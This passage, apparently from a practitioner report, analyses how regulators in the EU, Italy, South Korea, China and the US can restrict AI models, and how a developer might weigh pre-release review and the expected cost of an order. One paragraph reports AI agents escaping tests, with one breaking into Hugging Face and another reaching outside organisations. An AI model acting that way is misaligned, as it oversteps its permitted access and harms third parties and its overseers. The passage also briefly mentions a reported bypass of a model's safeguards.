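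A provider could challenge the legal basis for this power. The Commission wrote the procedural rules under two articles of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions interim bans. Under EU law, the Commission cannot use implementing rules to add essential elements to an act. Its best reply is that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the rules only set out how it does so in an emergency. No court has ruled on this. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission would probably have to base any fine on the underlying violation.

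#### Fines: Article 101

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission must first send its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing. The response can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings, and only named outside lawyers and experts can see the unredacted documents. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years in most cases.

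#### The provider's right to be heard

Article 94 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of an older product safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). An authority must state the exact grounds for an order and tell the company how to challenge it. It must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before issuing the order. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the order.

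Anthropic had none of these rights under the June letter. These rights might not have kept Fable 5 available, because the Commission could also have called the matter urgent. But Anthropic would have received written grounds and a review, and could have asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order.

#### Powers over the chatbot built on the model

The Act treats a model and the product built on it separately. The Digital Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, gives the AI Office exclusive power over AI systems that come from the same company or corporate group as their model, except in areas such as regulated products and law enforcement. This would cover a developer's own chatbot. For these systems, the AI Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a product off the market.

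This route has somewhat better safeguards. Before finding that a system breaks the rules, the AI Office must tell the company which measures it is considering. It must also notify a country's national authority before restricting a system there. A developer that sells both a chatbot and access to the underlying model should check which of them an EU order covers, because it may be able to keep offering the other.

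### How the Commission has used these powers

By early December 2026 the Commission had requested information but had not announced any restriction, recall or fine under the AI Act's rules for models. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, but *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) says they went to more than 30 companies on 1 September. Mätzler's date is more reliable because his firm represents providers in dealings with the AI Office. The requests covered security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

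A second round concerned AI agents that had escaped from tests over the summer. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. The companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

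*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The main legal dispute is over the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The companies can argue that the incidents happened during tests. The Commission will probably answer that the incidents show a failure to assess risk, which is a duty of any provider with a systemic-risk model on the market. The exemption is a better defence if the company had not yet released the model than if it was already on sale. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports doubts among legal experts about how far the Commission's powers extend.

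The European Commission seems likely to use its strongest powers sparingly. On its AI Act help site, it calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office's evaluation unit also had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which limits how many models it can test in depth. However, an interim ban on one model doesn't require a full evaluation.

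### Orders under privacy law

Privacy regulators restricted chatbots well before the AI Act's enforcement powers existed. Under Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. A chatbot can't answer users without processing what they type, so a ban can force it to shut down in that country.

#### Italy and ChatGPT, 2023

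On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. On 11 April the Garante published conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI added privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

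The shutdown lasted only about four weeks, partly because OpenAI knew what it had to fix. The investigation continued long after that. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026.

OpenAI had no office in the EU in 2023, so any national data protection authority could act against it. A company with its main EU establishment in Ireland, by contrast, deals mainly with the Irish regulator. Other authorities can still act in an emergency under Article 66 of the GDPR, but their measures can last no more than three months. A developer that opens an EU office and gives it real control over data decisions reduces the risk of a sudden national order.

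#### Italy and DeepSeek, 2025

The Garante used the same power against DeepSeek in January 2025. This time the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante rejected this argument in its order. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores before the order was issued. DeepSeek's refusal to accept the Garante's authority left little to negotiate, and the Garante has not announced an end to the order.

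#### South Korea and DeepSeek, 2025

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got a similar result without a binding order. It questioned DeepSeek at the end of January 2025 under the country's privacy law. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and accepted a recommendation to suspend its app. New downloads stopped on 15 February, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

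In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. The data included the text of users' prompts, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April after a suspension of about ten weeks. A developer negotiating with a regulator could propose the same restriction, because blocking only new downloads limits the spread of a service without cutting off existing customers.

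### China's filing requirement

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launching a service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most general-purpose chatbots open to the public.

A company submits its application to the regulator's provincial office, with details of its training data, safeguards and test results. A national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. Forbidden content includes threats to national security, criticism of the socialist system, discrimination and privacy violations. Officials can test the model themselves and ask for changes before the national regulator accepts the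 filing.

In practice, China's regulator treats acceptance of a large model's filing as permission to offer the model, although the formal requirement is only to file. The older rules on algorithms allow companies to file within ten working days after launch. A company that builds a product on a model with an accepted filing usually completes a simpler registration. The measures exempt research and internal use that doesn't serve the public in mainland China. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have it blocked.

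Governments without a filing system can also block a service on their networks. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexual images, and both restored access within about a month, after receiving assurances about new safeguards.

| Jurisdiction | Power over a model or service | Trigger | Notice | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Disclosure duties and fines; no approval needed for release | Missing or false disclosures, or an unreported incident | Published law | State courts |
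| EU: AI Act, Article 93 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | A measure the Commission finds necessary and appropriate | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | EU General Court |
| EU: interim measures | Temporary ban from the market | Apparent violation and urgent risk of serious damage | Possibly none; hearing and prompt review afterwards | EU General Court |
| EU: AI Act, Article 101 | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent violation | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings | EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |
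| Italy | Limit or ban on processing personal data | Violation of the GDPR | None required in urgent cases | Ordinary court, within 60 days for a company based abroad |
| South Korea | Recommendation or binding order to correct or suspend a service | Violation of privacy law | About two weeks in DeepSeek's case | Administrative court, against a binding order |
| China | Refusal of a filing, suspension or blocking | Public service without an accepted filing, or forbidden content | Review before launch | Administrative review or a lawsuit, in principle |

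## Deciding whether to submit a model for US review before release

Since June 2026, the US government has asked developers to let it test their most capable models before release. A developer may legally refuse, whereas Chinese law requires developers to file public chatbots with a regulator. The decision is hard because the US government keeps the terms of the review secret and can use other powers against a developer that refuses.

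### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump set up the review on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to know how its model scored.

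The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the order has no procedure for settling disagreements.

Some press accounts, such as O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), wrongly count the 30 days back from public release. A developer that relies on them will set its launch date too early.

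David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the clause that disclaims mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Sacks also secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory.

The clause protects developers less than it seems to. It limits only what agencies can do under one section of the order, and another section preserves their powers under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later. The Center for American Progress calls that action a stark contradiction of the order, but the action did not breach the clause.

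### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

The government was testing unreleased models before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, access to major new models before and after release. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). After Trump signed the order, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A developer therefore can't count on a published CAISI report to reassure its customers.

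With GPT-5.6, officials went beyond testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June. He spoke to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two days before the launch, and OpenAI then released only a preview to roughly 20 unnamed customers. OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. The agencies still had until 1 August to finish their benchmark, so it is unclear what standard officials applied. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public the next day.

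Accounts differ on who chose the 20 customers. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" their participation with the government, while O'Brien reported that the administration had approved them. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cites two people who told CNBC in mid-July that officials were now deciding which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

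The government's own records support CNBC's sources. In a lawsuit over the framework, the government listed 28 messages to AI labs, dated 25 June to 17 September. It said the messages identified trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. In practice, a developer seems to propose customers and wait to hear which ones officials have cleared.

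### The unpublished August framework

The agencies finished the seven-page framework, dated 31 July, by the deadline. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies on 4 August. They do not plan to publish it. An official told Axios that something being unclassified was no reason to "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

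People who attended the briefings have described parts of the framework. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is vaguer than the measured threshold in the executive order. In September, one source told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. A developer whose model is near the boundary will have to ask the government whether it is covered.

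The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once released. This could change, since Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing to obtain the framework, lists other reported terms. The developer holds the model in a high-security environment and logs all access to it. Officials from several parts of the administration review the model. During the 30 days, the framework restricts the company's employees from using it. A developer should clarify this restriction before agreeing, because engineers who can't use the model can't fix the flaws reviewers find.

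The secrecy is worst for companies outside the process. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the deadline. A company that officials did not brief has to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, as Semafor pointed out in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind any result.

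### The records lawsuit

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests with four agencies for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process. It sued on 1 September. The first 132 pages arrived in mid-September with almost everything blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) includes screenshots of the redactions. The nonprofit then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. On 30 October the government announced it was withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that refusal by 6 November.

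The government had to list what it was withholding, and for the legal basis of the framework it cited only a 24 May draft of the executive order. If the agencies have no fuller legal analysis, that matters little for a voluntary program, but it would seriously weaken any attempt to make a developer wait for approval.

The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified information, although the official quoted in August had implied that it was unclassified. A developer should ask whether it is classified, because if so, the company's lawyers and directors may need security clearances to read it.

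The government also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects some of the security information that companies share with it. The Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and in August the Senate voted to extend it only to 11 December. A developer relying on the Act should check that it is still in force before sharing information.

### How the government handled later releases

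On 21 July Google said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by early October the government had used the reviews for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Commerce Department manages the reviews. Curi's sources did not name the models, and the government has not published a list, so GPT-5.6 is still the best public example of how long the process takes, though it came before the framework.

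The process may soon change. A White House task force on AI has 120 days to make recommendations, so they should be due in early 2027. Its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi that AI regulation might end up divided among different agencies. He opposed fixed rules, which he thought could quickly become obsolete.

### Whether this is licensing in effect

The Center for American Progress argues that the government now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them. It adds that secrecy makes abuse more likely. Before an election, for example, officials could approve one party's national committee for early access but not the other's, without anyone knowing.

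The critics are largely right about the partner stage. A government that receives customer lists and replies with the names it has cleared is approving customers, whatever it calls the process. The White House has a better argument about public release because OpenAI could legally have refused the GPT-5.6 request, though nobody knows what would have happened if it had.

The June order against Anthropic, which critics also cite, is weak evidence that developers must take part in the review, because the framework did not exist yet and, by Anthropic's account, the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The order is better evidence that cooperating before a launch doesn't prevent a restriction afterwards. Kessler's July remark that BIS could restrict a model if its developer ignored the process gives the critics stronger support. He did not say BIS would restrict such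 a model, but the remark makes it hard to call the review purely voluntary.

In one respect, the current system is worse for developers than licensing would be. A license would give a developer legal permission to release its model, but completing the review does not, and Commerce could still send the developer a letter the next day.

### Reasons for and against taking part

The best reason to submit a model for review is to learn the government's concerns while there is still time to deal with them. If reviewers had raised the Fable 5 bypass a month before launch, Anthropic could have added its new classifier without interrupting anyone's service. Submitting also creates a record that the developer gave notice, which would make it harder for officials to claim that a launch had surprised them.

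Submitting a model may also have commercial benefits. The executive order directs agencies to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A presidential memorandum of 5 June also directs the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. A developer in the review will probably meet some of the officials who buy for those agencies.

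The most obvious drawback of review is delay. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer outside the process, unveiled its Kimi K3 model eight days after the public release of GPT-5.6, and CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with GPT-5.6 and Fable. Review can also expose confidential information. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and safety tests, and warns that hackers could target the federal systems that store the answers.

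The review could also help the government build a case for restricting the model. If the NSA finds that a model has dangerous cyber capabilities, Commerce has a documented reason to restrict it. Commerce had not made such a reason public when it acted against Fable 5. Skipping the review doesn't remove this risk, because the government can test any model once it is on sale.

Taking part is probably the better choice for a closed model with strong cyber capabilities. The delay usually lasts weeks, while a restriction after launch interrupts service to paying customers and has no fixed end. The developer of a closed model clearly behind the frontier could ask whether the model is covered and offer test results before giving anyone access. A developer planning an open release is outside the framework for now, but should still consider discussing the model's cyber capabilities with CAISI, since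 BIS can restrict the weights until the developer publishes them.

### Terms to obtain in writing

The executive order calls for rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The framework may already contain these rules. A developer should ask for a copy of the framework, compare it with the points below and put anything missing into a signed agreement before access begins.

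- The agreement should list the agencies and contractors that may see the model and the test results, and say when they must delete what they hold. The developer should mark its customer list and technical documents as confidential business information, because the government relied on that exemption to withhold partner names.
- Officials should use the model only for testing. They should not train other systems on its answers or share technical details with competitors. Where possible, the developer should offer remote access and keep the weights.
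- Access should begin on a stated date and end within 30 days, even if the reviewers have not finished. A change to the safeguards should not restart the clock. The partner stage needs its own end date.
- One named official should be able to speak for the whole government. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, the National Cyber Director's office receives the customer lists, and Commerce manages the reviews. The developer also needs a deadline for decisions on partners.
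- Reviewers should put serious findings in writing and give the developer time to respond before anyone asks for a restriction.
- The developer's staff, including foreign employees, should be able to keep working on the model. The agreement should also state whether the company may give it to foreign evaluators, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, during the review.
- Taking part should not count as an admission that the model needs an export license.

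A developer can't enforce the executive order. It might be able to enforce a separate agreement signed by an official with authority to make one, but this is untested. If officials won't sign, the developer should email them its understanding of the terms before giving the government access to the model, and keep their reply. This protects the developer less than a signed agreement would, but makes it easier to prove that officials later changed their position.

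### A launch calendar

Suppose a developer wants to release a closed model in March 2027 and expects the government to treat it as covered. The calendar below allows the full 30 days for government access, then 13 days for the partner stage, which is how long that stage lasted for GPT-5.6.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 4 January | Ask whether the model is covered; request the framework; send proposed terms |
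| Friday 22 January | Sign the terms; submit the proposed list of trusted partners |
| Monday 1 February | Government access begins |
| Tuesday 16 February | Meet the reviewers; get interim findings in writing; start fixes |
| Wednesday 24 February | Give reviewers the corrected safeguards; settle the partner list |
| Wednesday 3 March | Government access period ends; release to trusted partners |
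| Tuesday 16 March | Earliest planned public release |
| Friday 2 April | Fallback date for public release |

Public release comes 43 days after government access begins. A team that thought the 30 days ran up to public release would have announced 3 March, which is 13 days too early. The developer should not announce even 16 March until the partner stage is under way, because the order doesn't limit how long officials can ask for that stage to last.

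The 30 days are a maximum, so the developer can ask to bring the later dates forward if reviewers finish early. If they haven't finished by 3 March, the developer has to choose between extending access and going ahead. Its board should make that choice in advance and decide which unresolved findings would justify a delay. A credible report of a serious flaw would justify one. A reviewer's unexplained request for more time is a weaker case, but before refusing it, the developer should consider how likely Commerce is to respond with a letter.

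## Judging how likely a restriction is and what it would cost

The June letter to Anthropic is the only known is-informed letter that restricts an AI model, and nobody can estimate a rate from one case. But BIS has sent such letters to chip companies since at least 2022, and some recipients told investors what they lost. Their experience is a good guide to how suddenly a restriction can start and how much its length and cost can vary, though it is of little help in estimating how often BIS will restrict a model.

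### The letters to chip and chip-design companies

On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, by letter that it needed a license to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). AMD, a rival chipmaker, disclosed new restrictions on the same day as Nvidia. Fortune (2022) reported Nvidia's warning that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identified the legal basis as section 744.21 of the EAR, which covers military end uses, and noted that BIS rarely used such letters.

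A day after its disclosure, Nvidia said the government would let it support American users of the A100 until March 2023 and keep developing the H100, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). Chinese customers still could not buy the chips. In October 2022, BIS put restrictions on advanced chips into a public rule that applied to every company.

Nvidia then made a weaker chip for China, the H20, that complied with the published rules. But on 9 April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 needed a license too, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later the government said the requirement would last for "the indefinite future", as Nvidia (2025) told investors.

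Nvidia first expected $5.5 billion in charges (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). In its quarterly results, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of orders and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the next quarter.

In July 2025 the administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China, Fortune (2025) reported. Some Chinese customers had received licenses by late August, but Nvidia had not shipped any chips under them, according to remarks published by AlphaStreet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a public rule issued in January 2026, loosened the policy. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for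 the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, and for less advanced chips, subject to conditions such as independent testing in the United States. Sales still hardly recovered. The first H200s to reach China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter it reported in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

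In May 2025, BIS also sent letters to Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, which make chip-design software. Cadence received its letter on 23 May. Synopsys received its letter on 29 May and suspended its financial forecasts the same day (Synopsys, 2025). Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) called the letters novel because they covered all of China instead of named buyers. Chinese customers could keep using software they had already installed, but the companies could not send them updates or patches.

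BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July, less than a month after Washington and Beijing agreed to ease their export restrictions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025). Cadence's restriction had lasted 40 days and Synopsys's 34.

Synopsys had revenue of $1.74 billion in the affected quarter, below the $1.77 billion analysts expected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025). Synopsys's chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, said the restrictions had made customers hesitate over long-term investments, but he also blamed problems at a major customer and the company's own decisions, DIGITIMES reported. By contrast, Cadence more than made up for the restrictions with other business and raised its forecast for the year (Cadence, 2025).

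| Letters | Notice | Loss disclosed | Duration | Public rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD, August 2022 | None | Nvidia: up to $400 million in sales | About six weeks until a general rule took over | October 2022, restricting advanced chips generally |
| Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | None | $4.5 billion charge, $2.5 billion unshipped and a forecast loss of $8 billion the next quarter | No end date; first licenses after about four months | January 2026, easing the review of applications |
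| Design software, May 2025 | None | Synopsys: about $30 million below forecasts, partly for other reasons; Cadence: offset by other sales | 34 to 40 days | None |

### How far this record applies to models

Like the chip companies, Anthropic had no notice, since the letter it received took effect on arrival. The chip companies lost sales in China and a few other countries, while Anthropic lost every sale of two models, including those to Americans. A model order can therefore cost a larger share of a product's revenue. But a developer has no unsold chips to write off, and its customers can move to one of its older models almost at once.

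A developer that is the only one to receive a letter may also permanently lose customers to its competitors. BIS restricted AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, and wrote to all three design-software companies, so none of them could easily take the others' Chinese customers. But when Anthropic switched off Fable 5, its customers could go to OpenAI or Google.

The June order lasted 18 days, but that is a poor planning assumption because every chip letter in the table lasted longer. The government's goal is a better guide to how long an order will last. Anthropic could offer a new classifier and security commitments, while the design-software companies had to wait for a trade deal they did not control. A technical fix may not end an order that officials are using as leverage over another country.

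The record does not show how often BIS issues these letters. BIS does not publish them, so the known ones are mostly those large enough for a listed company to report to investors, and there may be many smaller ones. A letter led to a wider ban in only one of the three episodes, which is weak support for the common view that letters lead to wider bans. Since the June letter, BIS has removed its list entry for model weights without issuing a new rule for models.

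### Warning signs

A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often before orders than before normal launches. By that test, the best sign is a private request from officials, especially one with a deadline. Anthropic refused the Defense Department's contract terms on 26 February, and the ban came the next day. It declined to withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June, and the letter came within hours. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, and no directive followed. These are only three cases, and two involve the same company, but a developer that plans to refuse a request should be ready for an order the day it refuses.

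A credible third party's report of a bypass is less likely to lead to a restriction than the June events suggest, because people often find ways around models' safeguards. Anthropic had received other reports of possible jailbreaks, which it considered minor, and no order is known to have followed them. Commerce also took no public action against GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, although Anthropic found that both could reproduce the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report.

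Amazon's report stood out because a trusted company took it straight to the White House. The developer's response also seems to matter. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) reports that David Sacks complained Anthropic had "refused to fix" a problem he called "easily resolved". A developer that finds a bypass first has time to fix it. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to help it do this, although it says the policy causes real problems with customers.

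Measured cyber capability often jumps before a restriction, but also before launches that go ahead. Anthropic limited its earlier Mythos model to selected firms in April because it was so powerful, yet Commerce did not restrict it then. Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber in July, and no publicly known restriction followed. A developer's own tests may not predict how officials will react either, since OpenAI said GPT-5.6 was below its risk threshold and officials still asked for a limited launch. Biological capability is even harder to weigh, because no order or request against an American model is known to have cited it.

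Conflict with an agency probably makes officials less patient once another problem comes up, but it's weak evidence that an order is coming on any particular day. Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department for 15 weeks when Commerce acted. Two days after the letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted that "every passing day" proved his department right to have removed the company, Fortune (2026) reported. Just Security noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic and that some people suspected a link to the earlier designation. But the conflict was still going on in late October, when *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) described the company's share prospectus. By then, Commerce had not publicly reimposed the export controls.

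Draft orders and rules give useful warning of general measures, though many are never finalized or are finalized late. The replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, for example, came out eight months after BIS withdrew an earlier draft. In the H20 case, officials told Nvidia they expected the government to receive 15 percent of its revenue from licensed sales, but by late August 2025 they had issued no regulation requiring it. The government can also restrict a single company by letter without publishing a draft, so the absence of a draft doesn't mean that no restriction is coming.

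The chip letters suggest that trade talks with China are also worth watching. Kirkland & Ellis said in June 2025 that BIS might withdraw the design-software letters if relations improved, and BIS did so within weeks. For a developer already under an order, the talks may be a better clue to how long that order will last than to whether another will follow.

### A worked estimate of exposure

A developer can put a rough price on the risk of each launch with this formula:

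Expected loss = p × (d × r × s + c)

- p is the chance that the launch leads to an order.
- d is the number of days the model is offline.
- r is the model's daily revenue.
- s is the share of that revenue the developer loses for good.
- c is the fixed cost of an order, such as legal fees, engineering work and refunds.

A hypothetical developer has p = 5%, d = 18, r = $10 million, s = 40% and c = $20 million. An order would interrupt $180 million of revenue over 18 days offline, and the developer would permanently lose $72 million of it. Adding the $20 million fixed cost brings the loss to $92 million. At a 5% probability of an order, the expected loss is $4.6 million per launch.

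Suppose the developer can keep 60 percent of the revenue it would otherwise lose by continuing to serve verified users. The permanent loss falls from $72 million to $28.8 million, the total cost of an order to $48.8 million and the expected loss to $2.44 million. The saving depends on the order's terms. The June letter left Americans free to use the models, but an order to withdraw a model completely would make verification useless.

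#### Choosing the inputs

Daily revenue should include only the models an order would cover. Anthropic's other models stayed online in June, and the forecasting company FutureSearch judged that the order left Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, largely unaffected because it ran on those other models.

The share of revenue a developer permanently loses depends on what customers do while the model is unavailable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), twice the price of its Opus models. If customers had sent all that work to Opus, Anthropic would have kept about half of its output revenue from them. Customers who switched to a competitor would increase the loss, and those who postponed their work until Fable 5 returned would reduce it.

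A model can stay offline longer than the order lasts. Fable 5 came back a day after Commerce lifted the controls, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 18 June, FutureSearch's median forecast was that Fable 5 would return on 22 July, 40 days after the order, and it thought the outage could plausibly last until the end of January 2027. Each extra day offline adds $200,000 to the invented developer's expected loss, so a 40-day outage would raise that loss from $4.6 million to $9 million.

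### Why the probability is little better than a judgement

The 5 percent in the example would be the observed rate if one of 20 comparable launches in a year had led to a binding order. With so few cases, the standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 percent to 25 percent, so the invented developer's expected loss could range from about $0.1 million to $23 million. Counting the GPT-5.6 request as a second restriction would double the central estimate of the loss to $9.2 million.

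Even that interval is valid only if the launches are alike and independent, which they aren't. The one order was against a company already in a public dispute with the administration, and it came before the government had a working review process. A developer might reasonably choose a lower figure if it is on good terms with officials, or a higher one if it skips the review.

The table shows the expected loss per launch for different values of p, using the invented figures above. The last two columns assume a much longer outage.

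| Chance of an order | 18 days | 18 days, serving verified users | 90 days | 90 days, serving verified users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.9 million | $0.5 million | $3.8 million | $1.6 million |
| 5% | $4.6 million | $2.4 million | $19 million | $8.2 million |
| 10% | $9.2 million | $4.9 million | $38 million | $16.4 million |
| 20% | $18.4 million | $9.8 million | $76 million | $32.8 million |

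Warning signs can change p from one week to the next. Suppose the developer starts at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that a major customer has reported a bypass to the White House. If it believes such a report is four times as likely before an order as before an ordinary launch, the odds become 4 to 19. The probability is then about 17 percent, and the expected loss is about $16 million. The factor of four is also a guess, but writing it down lets colleagues challenge it.

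For many decisions, a developer only needs to know whether p is above some threshold. In the example, serving verified users saves $43.2 million if an 18-day order comes. If the system for doing this costs $1 million per launch, it pays for itself once p is above about 2.3 percent. For a 40-day order, the saving is $96 million and the threshold is about 1 percent. People who disagree about whether p is 3 percent or 15 percent can therefore agree to build the system.

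The formula leaves out losses on other products and future sales. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the government's actions might cause material revenue losses and "significant reputational harm", and that similar orders could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nolan adds that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections because of the Pentagon dispute. A developer that expects such effects should estimate them separately and include them in c.

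An average also doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes could be. After the June order, FutureSearch's median forecast of Anthropic's post-listing market value hardly changed, but the low end of its range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. FutureSearch also lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would list by late May 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent. Anthropic listed in November 2026. A large company can absorb a bad outcome, but a smaller developer that earns most of its revenue from one model, and has enough cash for only two months without it, could run out during a three-month order. It should plan for that possibility even if its expected loss looks small.

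## Preparing the product, the staff and the contracts

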